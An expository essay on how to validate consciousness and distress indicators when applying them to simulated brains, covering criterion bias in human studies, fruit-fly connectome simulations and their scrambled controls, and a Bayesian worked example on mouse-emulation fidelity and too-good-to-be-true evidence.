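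The penalties changed the criterion much more than they changed people's ability to detect squares. On a scale where zero is neutral and higher values are stricter, the criterion rose from −0.30 to 0.73 in the first experiment and from −0.59 to 0.60 in the second.

Fahrenfort and colleagues then used a program to detect from brain recordings whether a square had appeared. After they sorted the trials by report, the program did better when participants were strict. The difference appeared about 270 and 430 milliseconds after the image but not at 137. The advantage was absent without sorting, so a general improvement in the recordings cannot explain it. The effect was mainly in the unseen trials of the first experiment and in the seen trials of the second. Simulations suggest the experiments differed because the squares were easier to detect in the first.

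Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, object that researchers already knew reports were imperfect. They think the penalties were too drastic, because punishing people for certain answers would distort almost any psychological test, including a personality questionnaire. They also object that an instruction to choose the lowest rating only if "100% convinced" that there was no square asks about confidence rather than experience. They point out that the study did not measure how much the criterion varies under normal conditions.

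In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, Fahrenfort and colleagues reply that their feedback was always truthful and that similar shifts occur without punishment, for example when images appear more often. They add that acknowledging a bias doesn't remove it from the recordings.

Both sides have a point. If participants' criterion for reporting an experience shifts, a study can still show whether brain activity differs between clear and unclear experiences. But it can't reliably measure how much the brain does unconsciously, because that result depends on how cautious the participants are. A reviewer of Sandberg and Overgaard's comment also noted that reports can be easy to influence without casting doubt on consciousness itself.

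Cautious reporting affects the complexity index less than it affects these studies, because waking and dreamless sleep differ far more than two glimpses of a faint square do. But a cautious person who had a vague impression while asleep might still report no experience when woken.

Developers could make the same mistake with an emulated mouse by using the grimace scale to sort its runs into distressed and calm, then looking for brain activity that differs between them. The resulting neural indicator would reproduce the scale's errors, so developers would be counting the same evidence twice if they later treated agreement between the two as independent support.

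### Calibration and transfer

Koch separates two problems with applying such tests to machines. The first is calibration, which he defines more narrowly than Michel does. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 systems that researchers consider 30% likely to be conscious really are conscious. To check this, researchers would need a group of artificial systems whose consciousness they had established in some other way, and no such group exists.

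In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the indicator = odds before × P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious)

Suppose researchers give a program a 10% chance of being conscious, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the program shows an indicator that is eight times as common in conscious programs as in unconscious ones, the odds become 8 to 9, or about 47%. If the indicator is equally common in both, the chance stays at 10%. Researchers can estimate this ratio in humans, using people's reports as a rough guide, but they can't measure it in programs. Koch thinks it can still be rational to assign probabilities, as the Digital Consciousness Model (2026) does by combining expert judgements with assumptions from several theories. But nobody can check those probabilities against outcomes.

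The second problem is that even if the complexity index tracked consciousness perfectly in every human and animal, this would not show that it does so in software. To apply it there, researchers need a bridge assumption about what has to stay the same for the index to keep its meaning. The usual one is computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not what it is made of. Koch accepts that functionalism would justify applying the index to software if the program preserved the organisation that matters. But a program that scores like a brain might resemble one only superficially, and evidence from living brains can't establish functionalism by itself.

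Some errors that arise from applying a human test to a machine can be measured. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) examines a test of whether brain responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or jump between two states. The human version assumes that all stimuli share one threshold. In the planned test of a language model, different concepts could have different thresholds, and a mixture of thresholds can look like two states. When van Rooyen applied the human version's statistical models to 12,000 simulated data sets that varied smoothly, they wrongly classified 989 as having two states. An adapted version made no such errors and detected 599 of 600 genuine two-state data sets, though its uncertainty intervals were often too narrow. This procedure can find statistical mistakes before anyone tests a real machine, but it can't show whether two-state responses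 have anything to do with feeling.

To test the bridge assumption itself, Koch suggests comparing systems that differ from brains in what they are made of, in which parts affect which others, or in how they change over time, for example smoothly or in steps. Living neurons connected to a computer, brain-like chips and simulations built from wiring diagrams would each preserve some of these features. If an indicator stopped behaving normally when one feature changed, the case for transferring it across that change would be weaker. Stability across all of these changes would be necessary but not sufficient, because an indicator might track a function that continues in every system while experience does not.

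### A program with a brain's wiring

A faithful mouse emulation would be a better candidate for transfer than most software. Researchers looking for signs of consciousness in a language model must first decide what in the model corresponds to a brain region or a pain pathway, whereas an emulation contains a simulated version of the same pathway, with the same connections. On Koch's list, the emulation differs from the mouse mainly in what it is made of and how it changes over time. Developers can vary how it changes over time by shortening the time step or modelling each neuron in more detail.

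This advantage depends on the emulation's fidelity, which is in question, and on its level of detail. Koch cites work suggesting that consciousness might require the way neurons combine continuous and sudden signals, interactions between processes at different scales, or the limits that energy supply places on a brain. An emulation could copy every connection and still leave these out.

Developers could calculate the complexity index for an emulated mouse by simulating a magnetic pulse. If they recorded every simulated neuron directly, the grid would be far more detailed than one recorded from a human scalp, and the cut-off of 0.31 would no longer apply. They could set a new cut-off by comparing waking and anaesthetised mice, using the same kind of recording for the animals and the emulations. Mice can't report their experiences, so developers would have to assume that drugs which remove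 experience in people also remove it in mice.

If the emulation's index was high when it was awake and fell under a simulated anaesthetic, as a mouse's does, this would be useful evidence of fidelity, because the comparison tests how activity spreads through the whole brain without relying on facial expressions or any view about pain. A functionalist could also take it as some evidence that the emulation was conscious when awake.

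Tononi's theory inspired the index, but it also holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. This implies that an ordinary computer running a perfect brain simulation has almost no consciousness, because its transistors are not connected the way a mouse's neurons are, even if the simulated neurons are. Tononi and a functionalist would expect the same index from the same emulation but disagree about whether it could suffer.

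## Simulated fruit-fly brains

Nobody can try such tests on an emulated mouse yet, and the nearest existing case is the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped its nervous system, built a simulation from the map and compared the simulation with living flies. So we can count the independent checks the simulation has passed and ask whether any of them is relevant to distress.

### A model with one adjustable number

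Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons from FlyWire, a wiring diagram of one female fly's brain. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push it up or down, and it drifts back within a fraction of a second. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. The size of the push that one neuron gives another is

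number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The number of synapses comes from the scan. The sign depends on whether the neuron's chemical transmitter excites or inhibits other neurons. A separate program predicts this from the microscope images. The 0.275 is the same for every synapse and is the model's only free parameter. All the neurons share the same threshold and timings, and none fires until something stimulates it.

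When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also makes MN9 fire. But this was a weak test, because Shiu and colleagues chose the free parameter to produce this result, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. The result only fixed a constant, like the first measurement in the gas-law example.

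The real tests of the model used other neurons. Shiu and colleagues used it to predict which of 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region would make MN9 fire. They then bred flies in which light activates one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. It did for 10 of the 11 types that the model had predicted would make MN9 fire, and for 4 of the other 95.

The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This may be the source of the "95 percent accuracy" that Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* repeated in 2026. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, since answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The stronger result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that work, with only one false alarm. Eleven types chosen at random would have included one or two that work.

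Shiu and colleagues also switched cells off. The model predicted that flies needed six cell types to extend the proboscis to water, and silencing five of them did reduce the response. It predicted that five other types were unnecessary, and four of them were. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they suppress feeding, and tests in living flies confirmed this. Of the 164 predictions tested, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the screen of 106 cell types.

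The model's failures are informative too. A cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but the model did not predict this. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting an inhibitor, which has no effect in the model because every neuron there starts out silent. The model also failed to predict the role of a type called Usnea. It leaves out neuropeptides, which are slow-acting chemical signals. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the cell.

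### A brain model in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is the 2024 model, whose first author now works at Eon. Other groups had already published the visual system model and the 87-joint body. Eon's engineers connected these parts so that brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

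| Behaviour | What the brain model supplies | What engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | Sugar makes MN9 fire | The link from MN9 to a feeding movement |
| Cleaning the antennae | Virtual dust makes grooming neurons fire | A controller trained to imitate grooming flies |
| Walking and turning | Activity in a few neurons that run from the brain towards the legs | A controller trained to imitate walking flies, and a hand-chosen rule for converting activity into speed and turning |
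| Seeing | Very little, since vision hardly affects what the fly does | A separate visual model that feeds the brain |
| Escaping | Escape neurons fire when stimulated | Nothing yet, so the body cannot flee |

A real fly has over a thousand neurons carrying commands from brain to body, and Eon uses a handful of them. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for some purposes, but the controllers produce most of what viewers find lifelike in the video, such as how the legs move. Eon warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

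*Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, describes an experiment that shows why lifelike movement is a poor fidelity check. Bingni Brunton's group at the University of Washington built what it called a digital sphinx by connecting the wiring of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body through a small network trained to reproduce a real fly's gait. The body walked convincingly on six legs, although worms don't have legs.

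Eon's fly is better grounded than the sphinx, because experiments on living flies had already linked its chosen neurons to turning, grooming and feeding. But a trained controller could hide many faults in the brain driving it. According to Троицкий вариант, Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system by mid-October 2026.

### Two complete nervous systems

FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move the legs. In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, Google and other partners published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and about 124 million synapses. Researchers already had a similar map, called BANC, from a female.

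Hobbyists soon used the male fly's wiring to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reported in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of visual input. Some people online worried that the virtual flies were being tortured. Mineault answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, also thinks the simulation is unlikely to be sentient, but is uneasy about how little respect people show it. There is no validated indicator of distress that could settle the question.

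The new map's main benefit for fidelity is that it comes from a second animal, so a result that appears in both animals is less likely to be due to a mistake in one map. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the male and female maps in virtual bodies, using neurons like those in the 2024 model. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar in five runs out of five, and both resisted when a leg joint was pushed. Neither could stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably without an engineered controller.

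The two also differed in their response to a dark disc expanding on one side, like an approaching predator. The disc triggered the male's take-off signal in all 16 runs under each of 12 conditions and never triggered the female's. Much of the female's left visual system is missing its labels, so this may not reflect a sex difference. Such problems may be common. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares the circuit that tracks a fly's heading in maps of four flies, and finds that differences in how researchers reconstructed the wiring were about as large as differences between animals.

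### What survives scrambling

A sham emulation is a deliberately unfaithful model that researchers run as a negative control. If it passes a test as easily as the real model, passing is weak evidence of fidelity. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths in their model 100 times, and sugar made MN9 fire in only one of the shuffled versions.

Muñoz Arias scrambled the network to different degrees. Swapping connections across the whole nervous system or within broad classes of neuron silenced MN9, and shuffling only the synapse counts nearly silenced it. But when partners were swapped only among neurons of the same type, MN9 fired about as fast as before or faster. The feeding test can therefore detect large wiring errors but not a mix-up between cells of one type. The leg reflex was more sensitive. In most tests, it was weaker in every scrambled network, including those where partners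 were swapped only within a type.

Muñoz Arias ran only five scrambled networks for most comparisons, which limits what each comparison can show. Even if the wiring made no difference, the real network would rank highest or lowest of the six one time in three. He therefore gives most weight to results that recur across several kinds of scrambling and in both animals.

A sham emulation can also fail for a reason largely unrelated to the behaviour being tested. Minnick and colleagues put the female map in a virtual body and released it among walls and odour sources. They compared it with a scrambled version that kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, and with one that lacked the mushroom body, a region involved in odour learning. The intact version reached 95% of the sources and the scrambled version reached 18%. This looks like strong evidence that the fly's wiring contains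 a navigation circuit.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment from the published description. The table gives the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

| | Intact wiring | Scrambled wiring | No mushroom body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | 30.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Rebuilt by Muñoz Arias | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Rebuilt, with one number held fixed | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

The number in the last row is the valence, which measures how far the mushroom body's output favours approaching an odour over avoiding it. Minnick and colleagues wrote a rule by hand that compares the odour on the fly's left and right, then turns the fly by an amount that depends on the valence. Scrambling the wiring reduced the valence almost to zero, so the rule stopped working. When Muñoz Arias held the valence at a fixed value, flies with scrambled brains navigated as well as intact ones. When he switched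 off the rule instead, the intact fly did no better than a random walk.

Minnick and colleagues had found much the same thing. They restored approach in damaged networks by fixing the valence, and wrote that this did not show the wiring computes the turn. Their experiment does show that the intact wiring produces a strong valence and the scrambled wiring doesn't, but producing a strong valence is a much smaller achievement than navigating.

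Developers could make the same mistake with a distress indicator. Suppose they gave an emulated mouse a face and used one number from its brain to set the strength of its grimace. Scrambling the brain would probably change that number and remove the grimace, and they might conclude that the grimace depended on a faithful pain circuit. To test this, they would have to set the number by hand in the scrambled brain and see whether the grimace returned.

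### Counting the checks

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a simulated fly works like a real one. They can compare its neural activity with recordings, compare its behaviour with a real fly's, predict the effects of silencing particular cells, and scramble its wiring. The table shows which assumptions each test relies on.

| Assumption | Neural activity | Behaviour | Silencing cells | Scrambled wiring | Shared by |
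|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map shows the fly's real wiring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
| The predicted transmitters are right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
| Identical, simple neurons are good enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
| The model can leave out neuromodulators and electrical synapses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |
| The rule for reading movement from neural firing is sound | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three |
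| Genetic tools reach only the intended cells in living flies | Yes | No | Yes | No | Two |
| Scrambling changes nothing important except the wiring | No | No | No | Yes | None |

Every check relies on the first four assumptions, but comparing the model with a living fly can still expose errors in them, because a bad assumption will usually make the prediction fail. If the map or the assumed transmitters had been badly wrong, the model would be unlikely to have identified 10 of the 14 feeding cells. This comparison works for questions about feeding because anyone can see whether the fly's proboscis moves.

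For feeding, there are roughly two independent checks. One is experiments on living flies, in which researchers switched cells on and off and recorded from them. The other is scrambling, which shows that the success depends on the wiring. The video of a fly eating virtual food adds almost nothing, because it shows the same MN9 response with a body attached. The second animal only partly helps with the first assumption, because researchers map every fly from chemically fixed tissue. It doesn't help with the third or fourth, because Muñoz Arias used the same kind of neuron for both animals.

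The success of the shared assumptions with feeding also doesn't show that they hold for other behaviour. Extending the proboscis takes a fraction of a second and uses a short chain of cells. A model with identical neurons and no neuromodulators may be good enough for that but useless for a state that lasts for minutes, just as a mercury thermometer works on a mild day but can freeze in a Siberian winter.

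Some of the assumptions are known to be false in places. In living flies, a cell called APL inhibits the neurons that encode odours. The program that predicts transmitters got APL's transmitter wrong, so APL excites those neurons in the model of Minnick and colleagues. They left the error in because they wanted to test the map as researchers read it.

### A fly that stays alarmed

Fear usually outlasts the danger, unlike a reflex, which ends soon after its cause. In 2015 William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology looked for similar persistence in flies by repeatedly passing a shadow over an enclosed arena. The flies moved faster and hopped more, and some froze. Their reaction was stronger after more shadows and continued after the shadows had stopped. Flies that had been feeding left their food, and they stayed away longer if they had seen more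 shadows.

Gibson and colleagues could describe the flies' response to shadows mathematically with an internal state that rises a little with each shadow and then slowly decays. They argued that this state shares features with emotions, including persistence, intensity that varies with the threat, and an effect on unrelated activities such as eating. They did not show that flies feel afraid, but the flies left their food, which suggests that the state is bad for them in the functional sense. It is therefore a reasonable candidate for a distress indicator.

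Defensive states in flies also seem to depend on neuromodulators. *Serotonin distinctly controls behavioral states in restrained and freely moving Drosophila* reports that trapped flies kept still, possibly to feign death, when researchers switched on their serotonin neurons, and struggled when researchers switched those neurons off. The stillness depended on serotonin cells in the nerve cord and one type of serotonin receptor there. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* links another defensive change, in which threatened flies become more averse to things they see, to neurons that release a neuropeptide. Neither experiment used Gibson's shadows, so it is only a guess that his persistent state needs the same chemicals.

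Current simulations don't contain this machinery. Eon's brain model ends at the neck, so it lacks even the nerve-cord cells that release the serotonin. The male and female maps include such cells, but the programs that run them don't represent the receptors. Muñoz Arias treats every neuron as excitatory unless its predicted transmitter is one of two inhibitory ones. A serotonin neuron in his model therefore excites its neighbours for milliseconds instead of changing how they respond to other inputs.

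The simulated neurons can't easily hold a lasting state by themselves either. A disturbance to a neuron's voltage decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after 200 milliseconds (e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005). The disturbance can last longer only if neurons keep exciting one another in a loop.

None of the simulation studies described here reports a test for a persistent defensive state. Minnick and colleagues came closest when they stimulated a group of neurons involved in responding to threats. The virtual fly slowed by about 5 millimetres per second, while a scrambled version sped up. But they measured this during the two seconds of stimulation, so the result doesn't show whether the response persisted afterwards. The direction of the change also depended on activity elsewhere in the brain, since the intact fly sped up too when it had no background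 input from the smell receptors.

To run the test, researchers could let a simulated fly feed, show it a series of shadows and measure how long it takes to return to the food. They would first need a body that can respond to a threat, a working connection between its eyes and its behaviour, and controllers with no memory of their own.

If the simulated fly stayed away from its food, a modelling error would be a likelier explanation than the remarkable discovery that wiring can produce a lasting defensive state without neuromodulators. Minnick and colleagues have already found an error of this kind. In their model, a brief odour can activate about two-thirds of the neurons that encode smells, and these neurons keep firing after the odour has gone. In living flies, only 5 to 10% of them respond to an odour. The firing persists because the model treats certain connections as strong chemical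 synapses, whereas in the fly much of the excitation passes through electrical ones. Weakening those connections made the activity follow the odour again.

A simulated fly with a similar loop in its threat circuits could appear to be afraid indefinitely. To distinguish this from the state in living flies, researchers could check whether the simulated state grows with the number of shadows and then fades, whether it persists after they correct the known errors, and whether it disappears when they silence the cells that a living fly needs for it. If the simulated fly passed all of these tests, it would probably have the functional state. Whether it felt anything would still depend on whether living flies have feelings and whether a program can have them.

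Researchers would learn less from a negative result, though it would be easier to explain. If they expect a model without neuromodulators to return to its food at once whether or not the rest of it is faithful, seeing it do so should hardly change their view of whether the rest is faithful. The result would also not show that the simulated fly is comfortable, because the test could not detect distress that takes another form.

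Researchers could then add serotonin to the model and try again. If they adjusted the serotonin until the simulated fly stayed away from food for the right length of time, that result would show only that the adjustment had worked. They would do better to set the serotonin receptors using recordings of other behaviour, such as walking or sleep, and run the shadow test only once, after fixing all the values.

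## A mouse emulation worked through with numbers

A simulated fly has few independent checks, and counting them isn't enough to work out how confident to be. A small probability model can show how confidence in a mouse emulation and confidence in its distress indicator rise and fall together. Nobody has such an emulation, so the numbers are illustrative, but they show which way confidence moves, and roughly how far, when an assumption changes.

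### Two claims and one kind of check

Let F be the claim that the emulation is faithful in the respects that matter to pain. Let V be the claim that the indicator, the grimace score, tracks distress in emulations that work like a mouse. The developers give F a probability of 0.3 and V 0.5. At first they treat the claims as independent, so learning that one is true would not change the probability of the other.

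V assumes that programs of this kind can feel, and none of the updates below affect that assumption. Anyone who rejects it can read "distress" in the functional sense.

To run a check, the developers simulate an injury and then a painkiller. The emulation matches if its score rises after the injury and falls after the painkiller, as a living mouse's does. The chance of a match depends on which claims are true.

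| | Prior probability | Chance of a match | Product | Probability after one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and V | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.38 |
| Only F | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| Only V | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.070 | 0.20 |

Even a good emulation with a good indicator sometimes fails a check because of noise, so its probability of passing is 0.9 rather than 1. If the emulation is faithful but the scoring software can't read its rendered face, or the software works but the pain pathway doesn't, the right pattern appears only by luck. The developers have to set these probabilities themselves, because Hui and Walter's method of estimating error rates without a gold standard leaves too many unknowns when fidelity and the indicator are both in doubt.

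### What three matches do

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each row after a match is its product divided by the sum of all four products, which is 0.355. F is true in the first two rows, so

P(F after one match) = (0.135 + 0.045) / 0.355 ≈ 0.51

and V is true in the first and third, so

P(V after one match) = (0.135 + 0.105) / 0.355 ≈ 0.68

One match has raised the probability of both claims, though neither was established beforehand. For several matches, the developers multiply each row's probability by its chance of a match, once for each check. This requires the checks to be conditionally independent within each row of the table. After three matches, the probability of F is 0.90 and that of V is 0.95.

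Suppose the developers then discover that V is false, perhaps because the software was reacting to the lighting in the virtual cage. The probability of F falls by 0.31, from 0.90 to 0.59. Before the checks, the same discovery would not have changed the probability of F, which was then 0.30. The matches have therefore made the two claims dependent on each other. Refuting F would also lower the probability of V, from 0.95 to 0.77.

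The claims become tied because a match is especially likely when both are true. If the chance in the first row were 0.45 instead of 0.9, the truth of each claim would multiply the chance of a match by 1.5 whether or not the other was true. Three matches would then raise F only to 0.59 and V only to 0.77, and refuting one would leave the other unchanged. In the original model, each claim falls to this same level when the other is refuted, so any probability above it came from mutual support.

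F doesn't fall all the way to 0.30 because a faithful emulation matches more often than an unfaithful one even when the indicator is useless (0.3 against 0.2). The circularity would be much worse without that difference. If the chance of a match were 0.2 in all of the last three rows, three matches would raise F to 0.95, and refuting V would return it to 0.30.

Philosophers have studied this kind of support mainly through examples about witnesses. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement could make it practically certain. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, accepts this if each witness has some credibility alone and the witnesses have not coordinated their stories. The checks on the mouse meet the first condition, since a match has a 60% chance if the emulation is faithful and a 25% chance if it isn't. If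 the two chances were equal, even a thousand matches would leave F at 0.30. The second condition is harder to meet when a single program produces every result.

### A flaw that guarantees a match

Suppose the program has a 0.2 chance of containing a flaw that makes every check match, whether or not F and V are true. For example, the code that inflames the simulated paw might also change a variable that the face-drawing code reads, so that the face grimaces even if no signal passes through the brain. With this flaw, the check fails Glymour's condition because it could not have produced a result that counted against either claim.

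Three matches have a probability of about 0.126 without the flaw and 1 with it. The chance of the flaw after three matches is therefore

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.126) ≈ 0.67

If the flaw is present, the matches provide no evidence and F stays at 0.30, but if it is absent, F is 0.90. Weighting these values by the probability of each case gives 0.50 for F, and the same calculation gives 0.65 for V. The table shows what happens as matches accumulate.

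| Matches | F, no flaw possible | V, no flaw possible | F, flaw possible | V, flaw possible | Chance of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

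If the flaw is possible, confidence in both claims peaks after three matches and then falls. The first few matches mostly count against the bottom three rows of the earlier table, in which matches are rare. Once those rows have very little probability left, the main remaining possibilities are a good emulation, which matches nine times in ten, and a flawed program, which always matches. Each further match then slightly favours the flaw. As matches accumulate, the probability of the flaw approaches 1, and the probabilities of F and V return towards 0.30 and 0.50, their values before any checks.

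Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in several very different problems. In one, archaeologists test whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy by looking for a trace element in the clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results, then falls towards 50%, because a long run of positives from such a poor test suggests the pot came from one of those workshops.

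Gunn and colleagues also consider a police line-up. In an experiment they cite, witnesses failed 48% of the time to identify a culprit who was in the line-up. They estimate that witnesses pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time in a fair line-up, and assume that this rises to 90% in a biased one. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

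Unanimous matches lower confidence in the mouse model only because the flaw produces matches more reliably than a good emulation does. If both produced matches 90% of the time, F would level off at 0.56. If the flaw produced them only 80% of the time, F would keep rising slowly and reach 0.76 after ten matches. The fall could also be larger than the table shows, because the model assumes that flawed programs are as likely to be faithful as any others. If only one flawed program in ten were faithful, endless matches would push F down towards 0.10, well below where it started.

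### A mismatch that raises confidence

Ancient Jewish law addressed this problem by freeing a defendant in an ordinary capital case if all 23 judges of the court, the Sanhedrin, voted to condemn. Gunn and colleagues modelled such a court with error rates estimated for modern juries and a small chance of biased proceedings. In their model, the probability of guilt fell as the vote approached unanimity, so requiring at least one dissenter reduced false convictions. They caution that real judges talk to each other, so their votes are not independent.

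In the mouse model too, a mismatch can raise the probability of both claims. After three matches from a program that may have a flaw, F is at 0.50 and V at 0.65. If the fourth check is a mismatch, F rises to 0.61 and V to 0.78. The mismatch is evidence against both claims, but it also rules out the flaw, which has a larger effect.

Nine matches and one mismatch would leave the probability of F above 0.99, whereas ten matches leave it at 0.42. The contrast is exaggerated because it assumes a flaw that can never produce a mismatch. If the flaw produced a mismatch in one of every hundred checks, nine matches out of ten would give F a probability of 0.80, still almost twice the figure for a perfect record. A developer who sees a perfect record over many noisy checks should therefore look for a bug before trusting it.

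Repeating a test can't correct for a fault in the machine that runs it, as another of Gunn and colleagues' examples shows. Encryption programs often have to check that a large number is prime. Each round of a standard test detects a number that isn't prime at least three times in four, so 64 rounds should miss one at most once in 2¹²⁸ attempts. But a stray memory error can change one bit of the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in ten trillion after a month in memory. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical error rate, and extra rounds don't reduce it, though memory that detects and corrects its own errors does.

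### Running a sham emulation

Developers can test for the flaw directly by running the same check on a sham emulation, such as a copy with scrambled wiring. If the grimace comes from a leak between the injury code and the face code, the sham will probably grimace too. We set this chance at 0.9 because scrambling might occasionally break the leak. Without the flaw, the sham behaves like any unfaithful model and has a 0.3 chance of matching if V is true and a 0.2 chance if V is false.

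| After three matches | F | V | Both F and V | Chance of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sham run | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| The sham fails to match | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| The sham matches | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

A fourth match on the real emulation would move F only from 0.50 to 0.49, while a single run of the sham moves it to 0.77 or 0.39. The sham is more informative because its result depends heavily on the flaw, which matches on the real emulation cannot rule out. The developers should expect bad news, though, because on these numbers the sham has a 70% chance of matching.

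The order of the runs doesn't affect the final probabilities, but running the sham first could spare the emulation some pain. If the sham matches, the chance of the flaw is already 47%, and the developers can look for the leak before injuring the real emulation. However, the sham is a scrambled mouse brain, which might suffer in its own way, and nobody would know how to recognise it.

A sham's failure to match is good evidence only if the flaw would still have produced a match after the scrambling. Muñoz Arias's scrambled fly brains stopped navigating largely because one number had dropped almost to zero. Suppose that scrambling the mouse's brain often silences everything, so the flaw produces a match in the sham only half the time. A failure would then raise F from 0.50 to just 0.55. Developers can guard against this by checking that the sham's face still moves when they stimulate it directly.

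Some flaws don't show up in a sham. If developers tuned the pain pathway until the face looked right, the tuning probably depends on the intact wiring. A scrambled copy would then fail to match, but that failure would not be evidence that the grimace was genuine.

### More varied checks

Another possible remedy is to make the checks differ more from one another. This idea rests on the variety-of-evidence thesis. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, formulate it as the claim that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Triangulation depends on this thesis, which has exceptions.

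Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show that two positive results from one instrument can support a hypothesis more than one positive from each of two instruments. In their model, an instrument is either completely reliable or a randomiser, which gives positive results at a fixed rate regardless of the truth. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and the instruments test for a consequence that holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives positive results 20% of the time. Two positives from the same instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 80%, while one positive from each of two instruments raises it to 77%. The same instrument gives more support because a randomiser would rarely give two positives in a row,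 so an instrument that does is probably reliable.

This exception probably doesn't help developers who test a single program, because a bug, unlike a randomiser, tends to push results in the same direction every time. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) changes the model to treat unreliable sources as systematically biased. Claveau and Grenier confirm that, with this change, two fully independent sources always support a hypothesis better than two that share all their faults.

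Suppose three separate teams each build a mouse emulation by the same general method, and each program has an independent 0.2 chance of having the flaw. F now means that the method produces faithful emulations. Three matches, one from each program, raise the probability of F to 0.74 and of V to 0.83, compared with 0.50 and 0.65 when all three come from one program. Ten matches from ten separate programs would raise both above 0.99. However, using separate programs means that several emulations may suffer instead of one.

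Varying what the developers test, without varying the program, is less dependable. In a mouse version of one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, two signs of pain each appear in a third of mice in pain and only 1% of comfortable ones. The same software checks for both signs. It has a 75% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, there is a 33% chance that it always reports whichever sign it is checking for. If the probability of pain starts at 0.50, a report of one sign raises it to 0.79. A second report of the same sign would leave it at 0.79, but a report of the *other* sign lowers it to 0.67. Both signs should rarely appear together even in a mouse in pain, so the second report makes biased software the likelier explanation. Developers would do better to combine signs that most suffering mice show.

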